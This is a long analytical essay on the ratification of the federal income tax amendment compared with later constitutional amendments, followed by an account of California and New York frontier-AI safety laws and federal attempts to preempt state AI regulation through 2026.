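Congress chose the $3,000 exemption only after ratification, so it could not have persuaded the legislatures whose votes ratified the amendment. Legislators had to rely on precedent and promises. The tax of 1894 had exempted the first $4,000, and the Bailey–Cummins plan of 1909 would have exempted $5,000. Buenker (1981), in *The Ratification of the Federal Income Tax Amendment*, found the claim that "only the rich will pay" in state legislatures across the country. Supporters generally expected the tax to reach the wealthiest 3 to 5 percent of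 the population, but the amendment did not require that.

Buenker thinks the income tax is a clear exception to some historians' argument that business leaders shaped most of the economic reforms of this period to suit themselves. Business organisations and newspapers almost all opposed it, and nearly all the lobbying against it came from representatives of big business. Ratification therefore did not depend on winning over the people who would pay the tax.

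### States that refused although few residents would pay

Connecticut, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island had obvious reasons to refuse. They were industrial, largely Republican states, and in Connecticut and Rhode Island working-class Democrats from the cities were the only identifiable political force in favour. The refusals of Virginia, Florida and Utah are harder to explain, because few of their residents were rich enough to owe the tax.

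In Virginia, the most famous speech against the amendment was about federal enforcement much more than who would pay. Richard Byrd told the House of Delegates that "an army of federal inspectors, spies and detectives" would descend on the state. He expected them to open private account books and haul taxpayers before distant courts. He said Virginians already knew how federal revenue officers behaved. Other southern opponents linked the amendment to the Civil War and to federal oversight of the defeated states during Reconstruction.

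States' rights was the most common objection throughout the South, according to Buenker. Some supporters of the amendment dismissed it as a cover for wealthy interests, but most accepted that the concern was sincere and tried to answer it. Both views may be partly right. Georgia's senators had also invoked states' rights in 1909, then ratified within a year, and Arkansas reversed its decision within a few months.

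Southern state constitutions and election laws also kept most Black citizens and many poor whites from voting, so a legislator could oppose a tax on the rich without answering to many of the people it would have spared. This was true in all eleven former Confederate states, yet nine of them ratified. Disfranchisement may have made refusal easier in Virginia, but it cannot explain why Virginia refused when Mississippi and South Carolina ratified. Virginia's senators voted against ratification by state conventions in 1909, which suggests that the state's Democratic leaders had been unusually cool towards the amendment from the beginning.

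Florida's governor and the speaker of its house both supported the amendment. The governor thought the states' bonds were safe under it, and the speaker favoured ratification, though he also wanted the revenue returned to the states it came from. The legislature finally rejected the amendment on 31 May 1913, three months after it had become part of the Constitution.

Utah, the only western state to reject the amendment, did so on 9 March 1911. The rejection fits the 1909 forecast, which had stressed Senator Smoot's influence, but Utah legislators also cited Hughes's argument about bonds.

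Only five of the thirteen states in the forecast never ratified, along with Virginia, which was not in the forecast. That gave opponents six of the thirteen states they needed to block the amendment.

### Coalition and electoral swing

Thirty-four states had ratified the amendment by the end of June 1912, four months before the election, so the new legislatures of 1913 had to supply only two more. The election was therefore only part of the reason the amendment was ratified, although accounts often give elections much of the credit. The Reagan Library, for example, writes that the rise of the Progressive Party and the Democratic victory of 1912 made ratification easier.

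The elections of November 1910 are a more likely explanation for the faster pace of ratification. Democrats gained heavily, and 22 states ratified in the first seven months of 1911. The Milton Observer item credited "the political overturn of last fall" with the new momentum, and reported that North Carolina's Senate had just voted 42 to 1 in favour. North Carolina is a poor example of an overturn, however, because Democrats already controlled it.

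The surge came partly because most legislatures met in regular session only every second year, usually in odd-numbered years. For many states, early 1911 was the first regular session in which they could vote on the amendment, which Congress had proposed in July 1909. Some would probably have ratified it then regardless of who had won the elections.

By a rough count, a Democratic takeover was probably not decisive in 33 of the 36 states needed for ratification. Of these, 29 were in the South and West, mostly states that Democrats had long controlled or where Insurgent Republicans were strong. Illinois and Maryland ratified before the 1910 elections, and Michigan and Wisconsin ratified in 1911 under Republican legislatures. The last three ratifications had to come from states such as Ohio and New York, where ratification had failed in 1910 and succeeded after the Democrats won.

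The count probably understates the effect of elections, because Insurgents also defeated Regulars within the Republican Party in 1910, including in some western states. Even so, it suggests that the coalition supplied most of the ratifications needed and the swing to the Democrats supplied the rest. Democratic gains in the industrial states over two elections would not have been enough if the South and West had not already been ready to ratify.

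In *Special Interests and the Adoption of the Income Tax*, Baack and Ray (1985) used statistics to test what determined the amendment's passage. They treated it as the product of political and economic interests, and the tax as the means of paying for a larger federal government. Quantitative work from 2008 found that the farm share of a state's population significantly predicted ratification. This fits the long agrarian campaign for the tax, but farm states also tended to have lower incomes and to dislike the tariff, so the correlation does not show which of these factors influenced their legislators.

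Any statistical study of the final result is also limited because only six states failed to ratify, three of them industrial. A different outcome in one or two of them could change how important farming, wealth or party appears. The dates of ratification vary much more, but they partly reflect when each legislature happened to meet.

### The Revenue Act of 1913

Congress used its new power in the Revenue Act, which President Woodrow Wilson signed on 3 October 1913. The act cut the average tariff from about 40 percent to about 26 percent, and the income tax made up part of the lost revenue. Bailey had wanted something close to this in 1909.

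The law charged a basic rate of 1 percent, with additional rates on large incomes. For a single person the combined rates were:

| Part of annual income | Combined rate |
|---|---|
| First $3,000 | 0 percent |
| $3,000 to $20,000 | 1 percent |
| $20,000 to $50,000 | 2 percent |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | 3 percent |
| $75,000 to $100,000 | 4 percent |
| $100,000 to $250,000 | 5 percent |
| $250,000 to $500,000 | 6 percent |
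| Above $500,000 | 7 percent |

A married couple could exempt $4,000. Each rate applied only to the income in its bracket, so a single person with $5,000 owed $20 and one with $1 million owed about $60,000. Corporations paid 1 percent of their net income and lost the $5,000 exemption they had received since 1909.

The 1913 law taxed the very rich much more heavily than the plan the Regulars had avoided in 1909. If the Bailey–Cummins plan had charged its flat 2 percent on all income above $5,000, a person with an income of $1 million would have owed $19,900, about a third of the 1913 bill. Someone with an income of $10,000 would have owed $100 under the 1909 plan but only $70 under the 1913 law.

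The supporters now had to settle the questions that ratification had let them put off. The Democratic leadership initially planned modest rates. A group of Democrats whom Buenker calls radicals wanted to tax large incomes much more heavily, and demands from the Insurgents strengthened their position. The Democrats argued this out in their closed party caucus, then voted together on the floor. The final rates were steeper than the leadership had planned but lower than the radicals and Insurgents wanted.

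The Regulars could no longer stop the tax, so they tried to change who paid it and how much. They asked for lower rates, special exemptions, and a lower income threshold, which would have taxed more voters of modest means. Business groups lobbied for similar changes. The law did allow deductions for, among other things, business expenses, interest on debts, other taxes, bad debts and depreciation, according to American Heritage's *Income Tax and How It Grew*.

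The full bill passed the Senate 44 to 37, whereas the vote to propose the amendment had been 77 to 0. Most Insurgents had fought for the income tax for years, but they joined the Regulars in voting against the bill because it cut tariffs. By then the Democrats had enough votes to pass it on their own.

In 1917, Congress lowered the exemption to $1,000 for single people and $2,000 for married couples to help pay for the First World War. The tax then reached an estimated 7 percent of the population. Congress could do this with an ordinary statute because the states had ratified an amendment that set no minimum income.

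## Other constitutional amendments their opponents expected to fail

The Regulars' mistake in 1909 may have been a fluke, or it may be a common risk of letting a popular measure go to the states. Four later amendments help show which. The states ratified two in about a year each, and the other two stalled after Congress approved them by wide margins.

### Direct election of senators

Until 1913, state legislatures chose United States senators. Some legislatures deadlocked and left seats empty for months or years, and a party machine that controlled a legislature could pick the senator. According to the National Archives' *17th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*, the House passed several resolutions for direct election in the 1890s, but the Senate refused to vote on them. The senators owed their seats to the existing system, and they did not have to guess how the states would vote on an amendment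 because they kept it from reaching the states.

The states found two ways around the Senate. First, some changed how they chose their own senators. According to the Reagan Library, Oregon held the first popular vote for senator in 1908, although its legislature still formally elected the winner. Senators who had won a popular vote had less reason to defend election by legislatures. Second, many states applied for a constitutional convention, which might have gone beyond direct election. Congress acted as the applications neared the required two thirds of the states.

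The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's account of the Seventeenth Amendment emphasises a scandal over the Illinois legislature's choice of William Lorimer as senator. Hundreds of resolutions for the direct election of senators had failed before his case became national news. Democrats also gained nine Senate seats in the elections of 1910–11. In 1911 more than two thirds of the Senate approved the amendment. The House took another year to accept the Senate's version, which had dropped a clause meant to stop the federal government from acting against racial discrimination in voting. The states then ratified the amendment in less than eleven months.

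Aldrich offered an amendment to avoid an immediate tax, and the senators of 1911 also gave way because they feared something worse. But they could hardly have expected the states to reject a change that so many states had demanded. Their amendment let sitting senators finish their terms, which made it easier to vote for.

### Prohibition and the time limit

The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks, looks more like a repeat of 1909. Thirteen of the 48 states could block it, and only about half of all states had adopted prohibition themselves. American Heritage's *1917 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1992) describes ratification as an ugly shock to lawmakers who opposed prohibition but had voted for the amendment because they were certain it would fail.

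According to *Surviving Two Centuries* (Kyvig 1988), Warren Harding, then a senator from Ohio and later president, did not want Prohibition, but he also did not want to lose the votes of people who did. He believed that only the states that were already dry would ratify the Eighteenth Amendment soon, so he proposed a time limit that would let him vote for it and still see it fail.

The Senate debate of 1 August 1917, in the Congressional Record (1917), only partly supports this. Harding said he was not a prohibitionist and doubted that a ban would work. But he said he wanted a six-year limit on ratification to settle the question, because until then voters would judge every candidate by "the wet and dry yardstick". He did not tell the Senate that he expected the states to reject the amendment.

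Some of what he did that day fits Kyvig's reading better. Harding said he would have liked to allow each legislature only one vote, which would have prevented the kind of repeat votes that helped the income tax in Arkansas and New York. He was also one of four senators who voted to extend the ban to buying and using alcohol, a change the amendment's sponsor opposed. Opponents sometimes support a harsher version of a measure to reduce its support, though Harding may have thought it inconsistent to ban selling but not buying.

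Several supporters of prohibition distrusted the time limit. James Vardaman of Mississippi could not see why any opponent would vote for the amendment unless the limit helped the liquor interests. Cummins and Borah, who had accused Aldrich of bad faith in 1909, now argued that Congress had no power to set a limit. Wesley Jones of Washington shared their doubts but decided to vote for the limit because a careful count had shown that the amendment might not get two thirds without it. Morris Sheppard of Texas, the sponsor, thought the limit was a small concession. He said the states had ratified every existing amendment within six years, and Congress could resubmit this one if they needed longer.

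Boies Penrose, a Pennsylvania Republican, predicted that the states would not ratify the amendment, but he still announced that he would vote against it. He would therefore not have helped to pass it if his prediction proved wrong.

The Senate approved the amendment by 65 votes to 20, as *Time* later reported, and the House by 282 to 128, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5*. In either chamber, the amendment would have failed if nine supporters had switched sides, so the time limit could have been decisive if it won over that many senators. The final text allowed seven years for ratification, which *Why Time Limits on the Ratification of Constitutional Amendments Violate Article V* (Kalfus, 1999) describes as a compromise between the eight that the drys wanted and the six that the wets wanted. The states needed only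 thirteen months, so Harding's limit did not prevent ratification, whatever he intended.

The drys then misjudged the chances of repeal. Kyvig writes that they expected a constitutional ban to be permanent and thought drinkers would eventually accept it. As late as 1930, one senator said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. After a Democratic landslide, Congress proposed repeal in February 1933 and sent it to state conventions, the method Bailey had wanted for the income tax. The states ratified it in under ten months.

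### The Child Labor Amendment

The Child Labor Amendment of 1924, like the income tax amendment, would have given Congress a power the Supreme Court had denied it. The Court had struck down two federal laws against child labour, in 1918 and 1922. Neither amendment imposed a policy itself, and neither had a deadline for ratification. Both houses rejected proposals to add a deadline to the Child Labor Amendment. The House approved the amendment by 297 votes to 69 and the Senate by 61 to 23.

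This time the states refused to ratify, which is what critics had accused the Regulars of planning in 1909. By the end of 1931, Kalfus reports, six states had ratified the amendment and nineteen had formally rejected it, six more than opponents needed to block it.

Manufacturers, farm organisations, some Catholic leaders and the Sentinels of the Republic, a lobby founded in 1922 to resist federal power, campaigned against the Child Labor Amendment. Opposition was strong in the South, where textile mills employed many children. Because the amendment let Congress "limit, regulate, and prohibit the labor of persons under eighteen years of age", with no exception for farms or homes, opponents could warn parents that Congress might forbid their children's chores.

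The Depression and the Democratic victory of 1932 revived the amendment. Fourteen states had ratified it by 1933, including four that had earlier rejected it, and the total eventually reached 28, eight short of the 36 required. In Kansas, which had rejected the amendment in 1925, the state senate split 20 to 20 in 1937 and the lieutenant governor broke the tie in favour of ratification. Legislators who had voted no challenged the result, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that Congress, not the courts, should decide whether a ratification had come too late.

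By then the amendment was no longer needed. The Court had become more willing to accept federal economic laws, so Congress restricted child labour by ordinary statute in 1938, and the Court upheld the law in 1941. Although the amendment's opponents had prevented its ratification, they lost much of what they had been defending.

### The Equal Rights Amendment

The Equal Rights Amendment would have barred the federal government and the states from denying equal rights on account of sex. The House approved it by 354 votes to 24 in 1971, and the Senate by 84 to 8 in March 1972. In this case a supporter, Senate sponsor Birch Bayh, misjudged the states. Kyvig, who interviewed him, writes that Bayh thought the hardest part was over and assumed the states would approve the amendment automatically.

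Thirty-three of the required 38 states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment within 23 months. Only two more followed, the second in 1977, and four legislatures voted to withdraw their approval. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, led a national campaign against the amendment, arguing that it would take away legal protections from women, such as their exemption from the military draft. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints organised women against it, and Utah's legislature voted it down in 1975. The fifteen states that had not ratified held 28 percent of the population.

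Kyvig suggests that state conventions might have ratified the amendment before 1975, when he says its opponents became fully organised. Polls showed strong public support in 1972, but opponents could have campaigned in the elections for convention delegates, so his suggestion is only a guess.

Time limits on ratification had become routine after Prohibition, and the Equal Rights Amendment had one of seven years. Congress extended the deadline to 1982, but no more states ratified by then. According to Kalfus, the amendment was the first to expire. Three more states ratified it between 2017 and 2020, but it is still not part of the Constitution.

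### The overall record and the cases nobody remembers

Kyvig reports that by 1988 Congress had sent 33 amendments to the states, which had ratified 26. The states finished ratifying a 27th in 1992, an amendment on congressional pay proposed in 1789. They have now ratified about 82 percent of the amendments sent to them. Before prohibition they had ratified 17 of 21 by the U.S. Supreme Court's count, which is almost the same share.

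An opponent who lets an amendment go to the states in the hope that they will refuse it is therefore counting on an unusual outcome. The overall ratification rate overstates a contested amendment's chances, though, because it includes easy cases such as the ten amendments of the Bill of Rights. Ratification also seemed less likely in 1909, when twelve of the fifteen existing amendments dated from the government's early years and the other three from the aftermath of the Civil War. Kyvig writes that many politicians had concluded that amendment was impossible except in extraordinary circumstances.

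Historians cannot tell from the record how often opponents succeed when they concede an amendment expecting it to fail, because the cases that backfired are remembered better than the ones that worked. Suppose opponents had tried this twenty times and succeeded in seventeen. The three failures would have changed the Constitution and been the subject of books, while the seventeen successes would have left little more than unratified resolutions. Anyone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that the tactic always fails, although in this hypothetical it fails 15 percent of the time.

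The list of amendments that the states refused is short and complete, so it is unlikely to omit a successful use of the tactic. But historians have less reason to ask why someone voted for an amendment that failed, so an insincere vote can go unnoticed. Many more cases could lie among the thousands of proposals that never left Congress. In the 1890s, a House member who privately disliked the direct election of senators could safely vote for it because the Senate would block it. Kyvig gives a later example in President Reagan, who called for a balanced-budget amendment while his own budgets were unbalanced. Kyvig thinks Reagan was probably using the same tactic as Harding, though he allows that the president may just have been confused. Congress never sent the amendment to the states, so if Reagan was using the tactic, it did not backfire.

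Once the states have ratified an amendment, a reluctant senator who voted for it can seem to have been fooled, and people easily assume he was sure it would fail. Later accounts of Aldrich and Harding present this with more certainty than the two men's public statements justify. The mistake of 1909 was probably not unique, but nobody knows how often similar concessions worked as intended.

### Why some amendments succeeded

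| Amendment | Sent to the states | Senate vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteenth (income tax) | July 1909 | 77–0 | Ratified in 43 months |
| Seventeenth (direct election) | May 1912 | 64–24 | Ratified in 11 months |
| Eighteenth (prohibition) | December 1917 | 65–20 | Ratified in 13 months |
| Child Labor | June 1924 | 61–23 | Stopped at 28 of 36 states |
| Equal Rights | March 1972 | 84–8 | Stopped at 35 of 38 states by the deadline |

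The size of the Senate majority is a poor predictor of whether the states will ratify an amendment. Direct election and the Child Labor Amendment each won about 73 percent of the senators voting, and the Equal Rights Amendment won 91 percent.

Who expected to lose from an amendment explains more. Few people expected to pay the income tax, and direct election mainly threatened senators and the political machines that chose them. Opponents of the Child Labor and Equal Rights Amendments persuaded many ordinary families that they would lose something. Prohibition is an exception, because it took legal alcohol from millions of people and destroyed an industry. However, about half the states were already dry, so their residents had less to give up. The widespread losses may have mattered more later, when the country repealed the ban after less than fifteen years.

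Elections during ratification can help an amendment, but their effect depends on who is blocking it. After two years, the income tax amendment had 31 states and the Equal Rights Amendment had 33, each five short of the number it would eventually need. Democratic victories in places where Republicans had resisted the income tax amendment then helped it gain the remaining states. Democrats also made large gains in 1974, but most of the states still refusing the Equal Rights Amendment were in the South, where Democrats already controlled the legislatures. The Child Labor Amendment gained 22 states after 1931 but still fell short because it had started with only six.

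## State AI laws and the attempts in Congress to block them

State AI laws are ordinary statutes, so unlike the income tax amendment, they need a governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Two Democratic governors, Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York, used their veto power to get weaker laws than their Democratic-controlled legislatures had passed. AI companies and their allies in Washington also tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws at all, but lost in the U.S. Senate by 99 votes to 1.

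### California: a veto, then a narrower law

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it applied to any company doing business in California. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Passes AI Safety Bill That Divided Tech Leaders* (2024). Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence law, where a court asks after an accident whether the company took the precautions a sensible company would have taken. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

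Wiener presented this as a modest step. CalMatters (2024) reported that he wanted to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other leaders. Before the final votes, he removed a penalty for perjury and changed the legal standard that developers had to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The letter did not endorse the bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) pointed out, though CalMatters counted Anthropic among the supporters.

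OpenAI opposed the bill even after the changes. Two of its former employees complained to Newsom that it was fighting requirements it claimed to mostly follow voluntarily. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI. Two years later, xAI was suing three states over their AI laws.

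The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. An override takes two thirds of each house, or 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The Senate had passed the bill with three votes more than it would need for an override. The Assembly had fallen six short, but 16 of its members did not vote, so an override was possible in principle. However, the legislature has not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

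In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it wrong to apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses without considering whether the model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

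His objection to size thresholds did not last. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which the Senate had passed 29 to 8 on its final vote. According to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its strictest requirements for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. If anything, it focused more on the largest companies than SB 1047 had.

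The duties had changed much more than the threshold. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It has no general duty of reasonable care, and it leaves out the "kill switch" and outside audits that the law firm Steptoe lists among the provisions of earlier, stricter proposals. Steptoe adds that the law drew on the work of a group of experts Newsom had appointed, so he may also have felt he now had the evidence he had found missing in 2024.

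Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. Other developers had worked to soften it, and City & State New York (2025) describes significant changes made at the urging of wealthy and powerful AI companies.

SB 53 is binding, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that breach it. But the law mostly requires developers to disclose what they do, and it doesn't limit what they may build. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Newsom returned to outside audits in September 2026, when he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for them.

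### New York: a governor rewrites a bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that came closer to a limit on AI than anything in SB 53. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

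Hochul had until the end of the year to act. Instead of vetoing a bill or accepting it unchanged, a New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with the sponsors and legislative leaders, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature then passes a second bill that changes it.

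Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. The legislators won a handful of changes to strengthen it, City & State New York reports, but the California law remained the base. She signed on 19 December 2025. In her memorandum, she complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also made clear in the memorandum that she was signing on the basis of the agreement. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

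The Senate passed the promised amendments by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026, the Assembly followed in March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they also replaced a test based on computing power with one based on revenue. The sponsors kept a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the law's differences from California's.

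| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Test for the main duties | Over $100 million and 10^26 operations to train a model | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Frontier model and revenue over $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Much the same, with a state office that can add rules |
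| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In Tsebelis's terms, chapter amendments make the governor an agenda setter as well as a veto player. A veto would have left New York with no law, which Hochul did not seem to want either. Instead she could offer the sponsors terms close to her own preference, and they had to weigh those terms against getting no law. The broad majority for the June bill did not protect them unless it would also have voted to override a veto.

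Governor Hughes, by contrast, could only advise New York's legislators against ratifying the income tax amendment. Supporters of a state AI law cannot ignore a governor's objections, although they can wait for another governor.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. They were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed for cloture, but requires everything in the bill to affect the budget. The Senate version, which Ted Cruz of Texas championed as chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. States that enforced AI laws would have risked losing federal funds for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes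 amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, but it included no federal rules to replace them. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies made the moratorium their top priority, and that Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

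The opponents included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, by the count of Inside Privacy. They had several separate reasons:

- **Child safety and privacy.** Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the moratorium would undermine state laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also put children at the centre of his case.
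- **States' rights.** Some Republicans thought their states already had good AI laws and resented the threat to their broadband grants, according to Axios (2025).
- **Creators' rights.** Tennessee, the home of country music, had passed a law in 2024 to protect performers from AI copies of their voices.
- **Consumer protection.** Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, named robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as areas where states had acted, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.
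- **Distrust of large companies.** Markey accused the moratorium's supporters of trying to fill the pockets of "Big Tech billionaires". Blackburn, from the other party, also warned that technology companies would exploit the public.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so if all 47 Democrats and independents voted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four Republican votes. The House majority was also thin, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, threatened to vote against the bill if the moratorium stayed in, according to Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

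Cruz tried to win Blackburn over, and they agreed on a moratorium of five years instead of ten, with exemptions for certain kinds of state law. The agreement fell apart during the Senate's all-night session on amendments. By the end of 30 June, the day after news of the deal spread, Blackburn was sponsoring an amendment with Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it at about 4:30 the next morning (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025).

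The 99-1 vote overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it after spending weeks defending it. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* recounts that he withdrew the compromise and blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and several left-wing groups. He did not mention the Republican governors. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep the moratorium. Once the compromise had failed, senators who liked the moratorium had little to gain by voting for it.

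The days before the vote are better evidence of where senators stood. Cruz would hardly have cut his proposed moratorium from ten years to five if he had been sure of 50 votes for the full ten. But the five-year version might have survived if Blackburn had kept to the agreement, and there would then be no near-unanimous vote to cite. The fight was much closer than the final count suggests, as it was before the 77–0 Senate vote for the income tax amendment in 1909.

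### Attempts to override state laws without a statute

Republican leaders looked for another bill to attach preemption to that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They did not succeed, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead. The law firm Baker Botts explains that the order does not itself displace any state law. Federal statutes and regulations authorised by Congress can override state laws, but a president's instructions to federal agencies cannot.

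Trump's order therefore used federal agencies to act against state laws indirectly. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and she formed it on 9 January 2026. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband programme. Much the same financial pressure had turned some Republican senators against the moratorium.

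Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. By June 2026 states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), so the threat had not deterred them as a group.

Colorado did retreat. Its 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI systems that treat some groups unfairly in decisions such as hiring, was the only state law the order named. xAI sued in April 2026 to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an assistant attorney general accusing the state of forcing companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado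 AI Act*.

The court never had to rule on the original law, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but businesses had criticized the law since 2024 and the state had already delayed it, so it is hard to say how much the federal pressure contributed.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the law the commission used as its example no longer existed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had said in December that the president had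 no such authority either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Two judges have refused xAI's requests to suspend state laws while its lawsuits continue. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal let California enforce a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win. The case had reached the federal appeals court by July.

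The second ruling, on 4 September, concerned a Minnesota law banning AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department also backed xAI in this case. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, and he did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

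The states have kept both laws in force for now, but the rulings offer little protection to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Neither judge decided whether federal policy can override a state AI law without an act of Congress. xAI's free-speech argument against the training-data law could matter for SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information. If the appeals court accepts that argument, developers will have a stronger case against other disclosure rules.

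### Agreeing to block and agreeing to enact

The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium does not show that Congress is ready to regulate AI companies. A senator who wants strict federal safety rules and one who wants AI left to the states would both vote to remove the moratorium, because both prefer existing law to it. But if the next bill contained strict federal rules, the first senator would support it and the second would oppose it.

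Cantwell and Blackburn had some common ground. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work together on a national framework for AI. Blackburn had been willing to accept a five-year moratorium with the right exemptions, so she objected more to what the states would lose than to preemption itself. Some of the people who blocked the moratorium could therefore support a federal law, but they had not agreed on which one.

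In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would freeze state laws about AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would face federal audits twice a year, a concession to the states' defenders that the 2025 moratorium had lacked. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

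This is only one draft, and a quick rejection can be the start of a negotiation. Still, the response shows that people who had been on the same side in 2025 could divide as soon as someone proposed a text. Trahan was ready to give up state laws in exchange for audits, and most of the objectors thought that was giving up too much.

Supporters of the income tax also had different reasons for backing it, but their amendment let them put off the details. A law on frontier developers could also postpone some questions by letting a regulator write the rules, but its drafters would still have to settle what happens to state laws or leave that to the courts. The California and New York legislatures did pass detailed bills, and New York's senators approved the final RAISE Act almost unanimously, but by then Hochul had removed the part that companies had most reason to fight.

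Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, proposed narrower preemption. It would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover the first and third. On 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Under a federal ceiling, states could not go beyond the federal rule. Trahan's proposal addresses the main complaint about the June draft, but it also removes much of what the companies hoped to gain from a federal law.

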